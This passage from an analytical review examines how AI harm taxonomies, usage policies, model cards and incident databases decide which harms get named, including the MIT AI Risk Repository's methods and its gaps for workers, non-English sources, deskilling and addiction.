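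These concessions are less useful to an auditor than a declared exclusion. DeepMind's team could tell readers to look elsewhere for annotators' working conditions. Shelby and colleagues can say only where they didn't look, so an auditor knows whom to ask about the missing harms but has no list of them.

### Whom researchers study

How much the concession matters depends partly on how skewed the literature is. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) examined papers from 2018 to 2022 at FAccT, the leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The researchers could establish the participants' countries in 128 of 416 papers. In 84% of those 128, all the participants came from Western countries, and in 63% they all came from the United States. An earlier study found Western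 samples in 73% of papers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

"Participants" here includes people in datasets that researchers reuse. Septiandri and colleagues counted a German credit dataset of 1,000 people 13 times because 13 papers used it. This affects their participant counts but not the 84%, which is a share of papers. A more serious limit is that 190 of the 416 papers contained no dataset. A purely conceptual paper about harm in Kenya would not show up in these figures, though such papers are a natural source for a harm taxonomy.

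In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) study a much larger set of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to sort each paper into ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning based on its title and abstract. Another version of the model then coded the ethics and safety papers in more detail and discarded those for which ethics or safety was only a side issue, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

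Eight of the safety papers mention race, six of them only as a dataset attribute, and none names Black communities. About 11% of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts.

Much of the gap between 11% and 78% comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told the model to class a paper as ethics if it was mainly about harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, so most ethics papers were bound to mention such harm. They also told it to put social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. They acknowledge that this partly determines where research on race ends up, and they added measures that do not depend on the labels. They found 254 ethics and safety papers that focused on race, and only three of these describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, which the definitions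 can't easily explain. Even studies of toxicity filters that disadvantage speakers of African American English present the problem as one of ethics, although such filters are a safety measure.

Reading only abstracts is also a limitation, because a paper that discusses race only in its main text counts as not mentioning it. To check the coding, Silva and Oduro ran a second model on samples of the papers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.91 for whether an abstract names Black communities and 0.70 for whether it mentions social harm. One author then judged 131 disagreements between the models and sided with the original coding in 96. This check can't identify papers that both models miscoded in the same way.

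Silva and Oduro use the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter to interpret their results, and argue that AI safety rests on an idea of humanity that leaves Black people out. Counts of abstracts can't establish this, because a field that works mostly on interpreting, attacking and training models will name few people of any kind. By the same coding, only 28 safety papers deal mainly with control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, even though these are among the field's stated worries. Still, this explanation doesn't make the papers more useful to someone compiling a list of harms to people.

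### From the literature to the taxonomy

Shelby's team drew mainly on the kind of work that Silva and Oduro class as ethics, so the ethics figures matter more here. Only 77 of the 4,226 ethics papers, or 1.8%, name Black or African-diaspora communities. This is a lower bound, because the model missed abstracts that only implied these communities, for instance with the phrase "dark-skinned patients". Of the 254 papers that focus on race, 137 refer only to racial or ethnic minorities in general. Another 42 ethics papers, about 1%, are mainly about the Global South or decolonial perspectives. Together with the FAccT figures, these results strongly support the team's concession about its sources.

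Five of the taxonomy's 20 examples directly concern Black people. One is about adverts that mentioned arrest more often in searches for Black-identifying names, three are comments from a study of African Americans who use speech recognition, and one is about image results for the word "thug". Shelby's team seems to have partly corrected for a skewed literature through its choice of sources and examples. But it could choose only from existing research, and the speech-recognition study fits the American focus that Septiandri and colleagues found at FAccT.

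A harm to people whom researchers rarely study may also fit under an existing heading. "Cultural harms", for example, includes the export of Eurocentric ideas to the Global South. Counts of participants and abstracts can't show whether such a harm falls under an over-broad category or under none, because the people counting haven't tried to place an unstudied harm in the taxonomy.

Silva and Oduro built their 20 ethics subdomains partly on the taxonomy of Shelby and colleagues, which is another limit of their study. The subdomains are unlikely to reveal a harm for which that taxonomy has no heading. This resembles the convergence that Bowker and Star describe, because one team derived categories from the literature and another then used them to describe it. The coding of race avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the subdomains. To find a missing heading, however, someone has to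 collect harms from outside the research literature and try to file them under the existing headings.

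## Merging taxonomies: the MIT AI Risk Repository and inherited categories

Slattery and colleagues built the MIT AI Risk Repository by trying to sort 1,725 items under existing headings and changing the headings when items did not fit. This comes close to testing for missing categories, but the items came from 74 existing frameworks, so the test covered only harms that at least one of those frameworks had already listed.

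### How best-fit synthesis works

Best-fit synthesis merges many sources by starting with one existing scheme and changing it until all the collected items fit. The method comes from health research, where a 2011 paper demonstrated it on people's views about taking preventive medicines.

The MIT team's search for frameworks returned 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened them with software that learned from their decisions and moved promising records up the queue. One of four papers the team already knew to be important was still several thousand places down, so the reviewers switched to a different model, which brought it up almost at once. They stopped after screening 7,945 records, when the software was finding nothing new. The team found 43 documents through this search, the citations it led to and expert advice, and added 31 more from later recommendations.

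The team copied each framework's categories and sub-categories in the original wording. It chose DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy as its starting scheme, which was broad, among the most cited in the review, and had gone through several versions. A reviewer then compared each copied item with the definitions in the scheme. The team looked for common themes among the items that did not fit, added or reworded headings to fit them, and coded more items.

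Starting from a finished scheme saves time, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives coders a particular "lens". They tried to limit this effect by coding what each framework's authors wrote rather than what they might have meant.

The result is the Domain Taxonomy, with seven domains and 24 subdomains. Six of the domains are DeepMind's six areas under new or adjusted names. The team used the same method to build a second taxonomy, of causes, from a 2016 list of ways AI could become dangerous. This second taxonomy sorts each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment.

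### What changed in each round

One author coded the 777 items in three rounds of 100, 100 and 577, and discussed the results with colleagues each time. The paper's supplement lists the headings as they stood after each of the first two rounds, so readers can follow individual harms through the process.

| DeepMind's 2022 heading | After round 1 | After round 2 | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
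| Exclusionary norms | Misrepresentation and exclusion | No heading of its own | No heading of its own |
| Lower performance for some languages and social groups | Unchanged | Unequal performance across groups | Unchanged |
| Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | No heading of its own | Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Unchanged |
| None | Race dynamics and competitive pressure | Competitive dynamics | Unchanged |
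| None | AI sentience and rights | AI welfare and rights | Unchanged |
| None | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Unchanged | Split in two, with a new heading for dangerous capabilities |
| None | None | None | Multi-agent risks |

The first round changed the most. DeepMind's list had no categories for technical failures, attacks on AI systems or weak governance, and the team added headings for all of them, including the whole seventh domain. The three rounds ended with 23 subdomains. The 24th, multi-agent risks, must have been added later, though the supplement does not explain when or why.

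Exclusionary norms, such as a model's narrow definition of a family, no longer have their own heading after the second round. The supplement gives two reasons for that round's changes: the team wanted labels that applied beyond language models, and it wanted to cover AI welfare. Neither explains why the heading was dropped. The nearest subdomain is now "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", which is too broad. A tester could file the narrow definition of a family there, but would probably look first for insults and stereotypes.

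In the same round, the team removed languages from the heading that had covered them. The short description that replaced it mentions only "group membership", and only the supplement explains that models can work badly in languages with little training data. Data workers also appear only in the supplement, which describes AI companies exploiting refugees, prisoners and people on low incomes for crowdwork. The team recorded both harms, but an auditor will not find either named in the main table of 24 subdomains, which the paper recommends as a checklist for design reviews.

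Some loss of this kind is unavoidable when sorting about 1,500 items into 24 subdomains. The original entries remain in the public database, where anyone can search for "exclusionary norms" and find DeepMind's wording.

### What the coverage figures measure

According to the supplement, the median framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains (33%), with a range from 1 to 20. The average framework covers 67% of the seven domains. The domain figure is higher because a framework counts as covering a whole domain if it mentions any part of it, so defenders and critics of a taxonomy would quote different figures.

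The choice of starting scheme affects the scores too. DeepMind's 2021 and 2022 lists each cover 13 subdomains and its 2023 list covers 15, while the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues covers 10. The repository's team derived its grid from one of DeepMind's lists, so those lists were likely to fit it well, and a framework that divides harms differently could score lower without covering less. DeepMind's lists may well be broader all the same. The team also counted the three DeepMind papers as separate frameworks in its totals.

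Of the coded risks, 62% arise after deployment, 13% arise before it, and 25% span both stages or have no clear timing. None of the pre-deployment risks come from DeepMind's 2021 and 2022 lists, as one would expect from taxonomies that exclude training. The 13% figure understates how much the frameworks cover what happens before release, because the energy a model uses in training and operation is counted in the 25%.

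AI welfare, meaning the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, appears in only 3% of frameworks, or two documents, and multi-agent risks appear in only 7%. Unequal performance across groups is a much more established concern, but it appears in only 16%. That figure is probably too low, because the coders put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain. If a framework mentions poor speech recognition for some accents as an example of discrimination, the coders may not have counted it under unequal performance.

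A subject is rare in the repository when few list-makers wrote about it, however common or severe the harm is. Slattery and colleagues say that the right balance between risks before and after deployment would depend on how often the harms occur and how severe they are, and they did not collect evidence on either.

The figures also can't show a harm that every source framework omits, because such a harm has no row in the table. A framework that scored 24 out of 24 would match everything the other list-makers had thought of, but they could all have overlooked the same harm. The team could not place about 13% of the 1,725 items in the Domain Taxonomy, but these items do little to reveal such omissions. The paper attributes the failures to vague wording or to entries that did not describe a risk, not to risks that lacked a heading.

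### Who gets past the inclusion rules

Slattery and colleagues accepted documents that propose a structured classification of AI risks across several locations and industries. They rejected theses, book chapters, commentaries, documents in languages other than English, and documents about a single location, sector or category of risk. The following invented example shows how much these rules matter.

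An association of informal workers in one Indian state publishes a report in Hindi. The report draws on meetings with street vendors, domestic workers and building labourers, and sorts the harms they have suffered from AI into twelve categories. One is the loss of a day's wage when a face-recognition app fails to register a labourer at the site. Another concerns women who used to find work through a neighbour's recommendation, which no longer helps them because employers now hire through an app that ranks people by past ratings.

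| Inclusion rule | The invented report |
|---|---|
| No theses, book chapters or commentaries | Passes, because reports are eligible |
| Proposes its own classification | Passes |
| Names specific risks, not only general consequences | Passes |
| Classifies risks and does not just explain how to assess them | Passes |
| Not about one very specific AI tool | Passes |
| In English | Fails |
| Not confined to one location | Fails |
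| Not confined to one sector | Unclear, since informal workers do many kinds of work |
| Not confined to one category of risk | Unclear, since a reviewer might file everything under employment |

A translation of the report would still not qualify, because it would concern only one state. The report might qualify if the association removed the state's name and wrote about "workers" in general. A framework that never mentions a place satisfies this rule, even if all its authors' examples come from California.

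The reviewers seem to have used some discretion in choosing the 74 documents, which include a governance framework for public administration, an article on the ethics of ChatGPT and a paper by Hammond and colleagues whose risks all fall under the multi-agent subdomain. So they could have decided the two unclear rows in the association's favor. The language rule leaves less room for discretion, and the search was limited to English.

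Rejecting a document does not always remove a harm from the repository, because another document may mention it. The labourer's lost wage would fit under unreliable systems, or under unequal performance if the app fails more often for people with dark skin. The women's case would probably go under inequality and job quality. That heading covers lower pay and dull work, but an auditor reading it would be unlikely to ask whose recommendations used to get people hired.

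The repository draws on both Western and non-Western sources. Of its 20 most cited frameworks, five have a first author at an institution in China (including Hong Kong), five in the United States and five in Britain. The other five come from Germany, Australia and Türkiye. None of the 20 comes from South Asia, Africa or Latin America.

### How other lists inherit categories

Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, proposed a short standard document for each risk of a language model. A card describes the risk, who could suffer from it and what must happen for it to cause harm, with an example prompt and harmful output. The team based its categories of harm on those of Shelby and colleagues. Whoever writes a card must also place the risk within existing taxonomies, and the paper reproduces the lists by Shelby's and DeepMind's teams for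 this purpose.

As a useful safeguard, the format requires anyone writing a card to say if the risk fits none of the existing categories. Anyone can add a card, and Derczynski and colleagues encourage peer-reviewed evidence but don't require it, so that people can report previously undocumented risks. Cards marked "fits no category" would be direct evidence of missing categories, which the repository's percentages can't provide.

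A taxonomy based on incidents can inherit categories too. Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024), in *Not My Voice!*, studied 35 incidents involving speech generators, programs that produce or imitate human voices. They first labelled the incidents with harms from earlier taxonomies, including those by Shelby's team and DeepMind's, but had difficulty combining these into one scheme. The older lists named the harm but not who suffered it or how that person was connected to the system. In "swatting" attacks, for instance, a synthetic voice reports a false emergency and armed police storm the home of someone who has never used a speech generator.

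The team therefore sorted harms by whether a person is the subject of the generated speech, interacts with the system, suffers its effects, or is excluded from it. The incidents also led the team to separate harms that the older categories had combined. Criminals who clone a voice to get into a bank account commit identity theft. Hutiri and colleagues use the term "identity hijack" for cases such as a company selling a copy of a voice actor's voice, where the company may not care who she is and only want a woman with a North American accent. Some of the actors in such cases had signed contracts as early as 2005, long before the technology existed.

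Much of the older material remains. At least eight of the definitions cite DeepMind's 2023 list, and the taxonomy includes stereotyping and erasure, both marked "no incidents". The researchers had seen such harms in earlier taxonomies and thought they were likely to occur in future. Including them was probably wise, because a list based only on news would leave out harms that journalists are unlikely to report, such as the lack of a synthetic voice with a speaker's accent. Inheriting categories can preserve harms that the new evidence is bad at detecting, but it can't add harms that the earlier lists lacked.

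Codebooks for labeling incidents also draw on earlier categories. One team coded privacy incidents from the AIAAIC Repository into four groups taken from the legal scholar Daniel Solove's taxonomy of privacy. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes how AIAAIC's incident labels grew into the taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues. The paper takes its own categories from the EU's AI Act and international standards, so its list depends less on the research literature, though it will tend to reflect what legislators and standards bodies had in mind.

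### Why agreement is weak evidence of completeness

Similar headings in several taxonomies are stronger evidence that they have found most of the harms if the teams worked independently. Suppose that there are five teams and each has a 50% chance of overlooking a certain harm. The chance that all of them overlook it is about 3% if they work independently, but 50% if four of them copy the first team's list.

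Real taxonomies lie somewhere in between. Later teams add categories, as the MIT team did with its seventh domain. But even teams that never look at each other's lists may read the same journals and share the same gaps. Agreement is better evidence that the listed harms belong there than that the lists are complete, since several teams thought each of those harms worth keeping.

The best argument that the repository is nearly complete is how little its taxonomy has changed as the database has grown. The database has more than doubled since the three rounds of coding, which covered 777 risks, but the taxonomy has gained only one subdomain. If many harms had no heading, one would expect more additions. However, the new documents had to meet the same inclusion rules as the old ones. Broad headings can also fit almost any risk, and a single reviewer usually decided where each risk went. Slattery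 and colleagues have not yet tested whether people outside the team would sort risks the same way.

### The case for the repository

Slattery and colleagues have good reasons for what their rules leave out. They wanted a shared vocabulary for people who work with many kinds of AI in many countries. If they had admitted every specialised framework, a few very detailed lists about medical diagnosis could have dominated the database and its percentages. They advise people who work in a narrow field to use that field's own taxonomies. They excluded documents in other languages because they lacked the resources to find and translate them. They excluded theses because a pilot search suggested they would add a lot of screening and few relevant results.

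The repository is also open to correction. Anyone can propose a document through a form on the website, and the team reviews proposals twice a year and dates each update. It accepted 22 of the 44 documents recommended between May 2024 and March 2025, and 9 of the next 78. DeepMind's list, by contrast, changed only with new papers.

This defence works well when people use the repository as a map of general frameworks. It is weaker for another use the paper recommends, where a company shows due diligence by documenting how it handles each relevant subdomain. A company that sells hiring software in the Indian state could do this conscientiously and never learn of the women's complaint. The MIT team could reduce the problem by publishing a companion list of the regional and single-topic frameworks it excluded, though the Hindi report would still be missing unless someone who reads Hindi submitted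 it.

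## How developers' policies and documentation frame harm

The MIT repository collects general classifications of risk, but AI companies also describe harm in more routine documents. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. A model card is a short description that a developer publishes with a model, sometimes with a section on its risks. Critics say that in such documents developers tend to describe harm as a bad output or a forbidden use, which they can filter or ban. Harm that arises from deployment, labour or institutions, on this view, then gets no heading, or one that misses what matters to the people harmed.

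Suppose a warehouse company has a chatbot summarize its workers' messages and list the workers who seem least committed. The summaries are polite and contain nothing dangerous. The workers find out and stop discussing pay, and some on the list lose shifts. A filter for toxic or dangerous text would not block the summaries, because the harm comes from how the manager uses them.

### What usage policies forbid

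*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* can be used to check the charge against usage policies from 2023 and 2024. It covers 16 policies, grouped into 13 sets, from nine developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu. It also covers eight government documents: two EU laws, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and five Chinese regulations.

The researchers read each document line by line and recorded every risk it named, without using language models, to avoid invented entries. When two documents banned similar things in different words, the researchers gave them a single label. For example, OpenAI banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice that no qualified professional had reviewed, and Google's policy for its Gemma models banned the unlicensed practice of such professions. Only Google also mentioned accounting and government services,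 so these became categories of their own. The team then grouped its 314 detailed categories into 45 broader ones, and grouped those twice more.

The researchers produced 132 of the 314 categories by combining each discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as caste and pregnancy, and each privacy violation with each type of sensitive data. These combinations are useful to testers, since a model may treat women fairly and still discriminate by caste, but the policies don't describe 314 different kinds of harm.

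The companies agreed most about privacy, crime and abusive content:

| Broader category | Sets of company policies that cover it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Harassment; unauthorised privacy violations; sensitive data; other unlawful activities | 13 |
| Child sexual abuse; monetised sexual content; celebrating suffering | 12 |
| Violating specific rights, such as intellectual property | 7 |
| Autonomous unsafe operation of systems | 6 |
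| Offensive language; disrupting social order; unfair market practices | 2 |
| Non-consensual nudity; deterring democratic participation | 1 |
| Disempowering workers | 0 |

Even the agreement at the top of the table is partly superficial. The team found 11 forms of harassment across the policies, including threats, shaming and publishing someone's private details, but no company's policy covered more than six.

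"Disempowering workers" includes worsening the quality of jobs and subjecting workers to undue surveillance, so the warehouse's chatbot would belong under that heading. The taxonomy has the heading only because the executive order mentions these harms. Without the heading, nobody could have counted the companies that omit it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a list rebuilt from the policies now in force might not include the heading.

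This omission is more telling than the absence of annotators' pay, for example. A usage policy sets rules for customers, so nobody would expect it to list harms that the company itself causes. But customers are the ones who put their workers under surveillance, and a company could ban that as easily as it bans harassment. Some of the worst cases may fall under the ban on unlawful activities, which every set contains in some form, though that ban doesn't help a worker whose employer is watching her legally.

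The AIR 2024 team cautions that analysing companies' written policies does not measure what the companies do about a risk, and a policy may omit a risk for an innocent reason. Only Stability AI's policy dealt with non-consensual nudity, probably because Stability specialises in generating images and a company that offers only text has less reason to mention it. The researchers also excluded the separate frameworks that companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, so the counts leave out much of what companies have written about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

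Regulators influence these lists too. DeepSeek's policies covered the most categories, and it was the only one of the nine developers offering services in the EU, the United States and China. Some of the additional categories, such as "subverting state power", come from Chinese rules, and the team considers it censorship to force companies to prevent these supposed harms. DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies each covered more than 90% of the risk categories in China's 2023 measures on generative AI. A longer list may therefore protect the government that asked for it more than the model's users.

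The counts also become outdated quickly. Between its 2023 and 2024 policies, OpenAI dropped its categories on depicting violence and on military uses, and added detail on political manipulation and election interference.

### What developers write on model cards

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared developers' descriptions of risk with researchers' descriptions and with reported incidents. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 64,116 of the cards (14%) had a section on risks, down from 17% in 2022, and about 85% of these sections had no substantive content. Nearly 53,000 cards still had the template's request for details in place of a description of risks.

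The other 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, but many developers had copied their text from another card. Rao and colleagues kept one card for each distinct text, which left 2,672. GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, extracted the risks as short phrases, and the team removed repetitions, leaving 2,863 unique risks. GPT-4o then sorted these risks into the seven domains of the MIT repository, along with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, whose volunteer editors work from press reports. To represent researchers' view of risk, the team used an earlier version of the MIT repository, with 967 risks that the repository's team had already sorted.

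| Domain | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40% together with system failures | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | Included above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
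| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

(The 40% is what remains of the researchers' total after subtracting the other five domains.)

The figures for socioeconomic and environmental harm support the charge. As a share of all the harms each group mentions, researchers mention it at least nine times as often as developers do. Incident data can't settle which group's emphasis is closer to right. This kind of harm makes up 4% of incidents, which is closer to the developers' figure, but Rao and colleagues point out that such harms build up slowly and are hard to trace, so they seldom make the news. A translator's pay, for example, usually falls without a single event that a newspaper could report, as it could the appearance of a deepfake of a politician.

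The developers' figure for malicious use, 4%, is far below the 22% in the incident records. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use, but this seems too strong for the researchers, whose figure is 17%. The developers also have a partial excuse, since a company that forbids scams in its usage policy may see no need to repeat this on a model card. The excuse is weaker on Hugging Face, where people can download many of the models and run them on their own computers. The developer then has no platform on which to enforce a policy, and the card is one of the few places for a warning.

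In one of the cards, the developer of a text-to-video model framed harm as an output, listing the risk "outputs realistic faces". In one recorded incident, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Realistic faces make such a fraud work, but the phrase describes a feature of the model that many buyers would consider a selling point, without mentioning the fraud or anyone who might lose money.

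### How well do developers' concerns match the incidents?

Discrimination and system failures account for 81% of the risks that developers mention and 51% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that developers' main concerns are relevant. However, the match is only between broad headings. Under system failures, developers list problems such as "misclassification due to tokenization", meaning errors caused by how a model splits up text. The same heading includes an incident in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. Nobody could have foreseen this accident from reading the cards. The heading also reflects an engineer's view of the accident, which the workers would call a workplace injury.

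The percentages also depend on the choice of headings. When Rao and colleagues sorted the same developer risks with DeepMind's taxonomy, which has no heading for system failures, the share under representation and toxicity rose from 44% to over 62%.

GPT-4o's sorting seems good enough for comparisons this coarse. It matched human coders on 84% of a sample of 50 risks, and when the team reviewed the whole catalogue by hand, they judged fewer than 1% of the risks to be misplaced.

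The effect of copying is harder to assess. The comparison uses all 37,401 mentions, so a sentence on a popular model's card counts again whenever someone adapts the model and keeps the text. That measures how far the wording has spread, not how many developers have thought about the risk. The paper also gives 44% and 37% as the shares among the unique risks in its catalogue. Either copying barely changed the shares, or the paper uses one set of figures for both counts.

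The three sources also cover different things. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, while the incidents also involve robots and search engines. Many of the developers are also researchers, and companies' internal records don't appear on the site. Small differences between the columns therefore mean little, but a gap as wide as the one on socioeconomic harm is hard to explain this way.

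### People outside the conversation

In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 specialists to San Francisco to discuss the safety of open models, which anyone can download and adapt. In the proceedings of this Columbia Convening, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that existing taxonomies "likely overrepresent the perspectives" of developers. The co-authors include people from Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, so the criticism comes partly from within developers, but it is a judgement that they don't support with a count.

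The proceedings explain the problem by comparing AI with cars. A safety standard may protect only the driver, or it may also protect small children in the back and pedestrians. A bigger car may please its buyer but put everyone else on the road at greater risk. The proceedings argue that discussions of AI safety pay too much attention to users and people who see a system's output, and neglect people whose lives depend on its decisions, such as those whose benefits an algorithm calculates. For example, an asylum seeker may never see the faulty machine translation that damages her application.

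Even so, François and colleagues started from existing taxonomies, including AIR 2024. They concentrated on measures that fit into current development practice, and left AI's effects on work, education and the environment for later research. This was a sensible way to produce something useful from six weeks of preparation and a meeting. It also shows how people who object to the developer's view can still reproduce it, because those who start by asking what a developer can do now tend to focus on outputs and filters.

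### Deskilling and addiction

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) examines whether developers' documents leave out deskilling, the gradual loss of a skill that a person has handed over to an AI system, and chatbot addiction, in which a person can't control their use despite serious consequences. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for keywords in the technical reports, model cards and similar documents of seven developers from 2022 to 2025, and checked by hand whether each word had the relevant meaning. They counted a topic as considered if a developer discussed it, tested for it or intended to reduce it. Developers had covered discrimination and hate speech from the start, but gave far less attention to deskilling and addiction.

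The same team searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to cognition or mental health. Over all four years, the team found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

These counts are probably too low. The keywords for deskilling were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so a paper about students who can no longer plan an essay unaided would count only if its title or abstract used one of them. There were also too many papers to check by hand, and Chalkidis and Søgaard say the results show general trends, not exact numbers. Still, missed synonyms are unlikely to account for a figure as small as ten in 18,000. Developers also rarely mentioned such harms in the model cards, where overreliance and loss of agency made up 0.6% of the risks.

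Researchers outside these conferences have studied the subject. Shelby's team included deskilling in its taxonomy, under the very broad heading "macro socio-economic harms". Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors became worse at colonoscopies after working regularly with an AI assistant. Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, collaborating with OpenAI, followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. A company may therefore help to study a harm that its published safety documents barely mention.

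The evidence that these harms are widespread is still weak. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that most of the studies they review are surveys in which people describe themselves at a single moment. A link between loneliness and chatbot use in such a survey may only mean that lonely people use chatbots more. The studies justify listing deskilling and addiction as risks, but they don't show how many people have suffered either.

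Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect, which they say rest heavily on their own perception. The reasons include regulators' demands, commercial incentives and industry's influence on academic research. Based on the evidence above, I think the most persuasive reason is that some threats are easier to see than others.

 A tester can spot a slur in a single answer, but dependence develops over many conversations, each of which may look harmless.

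### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that they name the harms they can test for and act on. A heading in a usage policy can quickly lead to a test. *AIR-Bench 2024*, for example, turned the policy-based categories into 5,694 prompts that anyone can give a model. As Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain, almost all taxonomies come without tests, and a heading about institutions does little for a worker if no one checks for the harm.

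Company policies also cover harms that governments describe only vaguely. Many specifically ban encouraging self-harm, for example, while the laws and regulations that AIR 2024 reviewed tend to be more general. Together, the company policies covered more categories than the government ones.

A technical test can also take into account the position of the person harmed. Galdon Clavell and colleagues distinguish between leaks of personal data that a user typed in and leaks of personal data from the model's training data. They give the first kind the worst severity score when it occurs in 60% of trials, and the second when it occurs in 30%. They treat the second kind more strictly because a user has some awareness of having shared the information, while a person in the training data may not know that the model holds it.

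This reply justifies a short, testable list as a working tool for developers. It is a weaker defence of leaving out workers, deskilling or addiction, because developers could act on these too. A usage policy could forbid undue surveillance of workers. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that chatbots on free plans already stop answering for several hours once a user reaches a limit. Companies set those limits for financial reasons, but they could also use them to protect heavy users from addiction. Chinese regulators have announced measures that include time quotas.

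## Taxonomies built from incident reports and users' posts

Some researchers start from harm that has already happened to people, whereas usage policies and model cards start from what a model can produce or what a customer may do with it. If criminals clone a voice and empty a pensioner's bank account, researchers can classify the case even if no expert predicted it. But first somebody has to connect the case to AI, write about it and submit it to a collection, and harms can be missed at each step.

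### How a case gets into a database

Human editors review the entries in both the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), both rely mainly on news and trade media, and anyone can submit a report. Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database with aviation as his model, hoping that shared reports would make AI safer. Its main intended users are product managers, risk officers and engineers, much the same audience as for the expert-built lists.

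The database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions. Just 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of those submissions, an average of about 40 each. Most contributors submit an article they happen to have read, so a case usually enters the database only if a journalist writes about it and someone in this fairly small group sees the article. But *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) also found posts from Medium and Twitter among the sources for about 450 incidents.

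Some contributors use Google Translate or a language model to cover sources in other languages. But Mengesha and colleagues say that databases built on news over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English. AIAAIC also takes court records and research reports. Abercrombie and colleagues estimate that its cases draw on more than 10,000 reports from around the world, but they give no breakdown by country or language, so the collection could still be mostly American.

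Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. The harm has to be detectable, and someone has to recognise it as an AI failure. A record has to survive and reach a person who reports it. The report then has to reach the database, and the case has to fit the database's definition. The losses multiply across the filters, so a harm with a hypothetical 90% chance of passing each one would have a 53% chance of getting into the database. If the chance at each filter were 50%, the overall chance would be less than 2%.

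A shocking answer from a chatbot in the United States will probably be reported, because it spreads on social media and the company has to comment. The researchers contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody there can afford to sue, no journalist covers the story, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

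Harms that do reach an incident database may be hard to record as separate incidents. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the database's editors discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care. The editors could not tell when the harm began or ended, or whether to count each family as a separate incident, and the database has a single entry for all of them.

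Counting entries is a poor way to measure harm because one entry can represent many conversations. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the database for conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The model found 12 matching entries and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Three of the entries described wider patterns, and one of these used figures from OpenAI.

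### How the volunteers built the AIAAIC taxonomy

The taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues draws on more than 1,500 AIAAIC cases, but the cases probably shaped it less than readers might assume from that number. The working group first asked about 50 users of the repository what they needed, then drafted a taxonomy using earlier taxonomies and human-rights charters, such as the European Convention on Human Rights. Experts at universities, news publishers and non-governmental organisations commented on the draft, particularly on economics, law, politics and sustainability. Between February and April 2024, the group tested it in nine rounds, making more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. Those incidents are less than 3% of the collection, although the group's volunteers may have had many other cases in mind when they wrote the draft.

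The final taxonomy has 69 sub-categories under nine types of harm: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. Most of the sub-categories under human rights and civil liberties are named for something a person loses, such as privacy, a welfare benefit or the right to a fair legal process.

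This helps with cases that developers' documents leave out. The case of the warehouse workers who stopped discussing pay after a chatbot ranked their commitment would fit under "loss of freedom of assembly/association". But that heading probably comes more from the charters than from incident reports.

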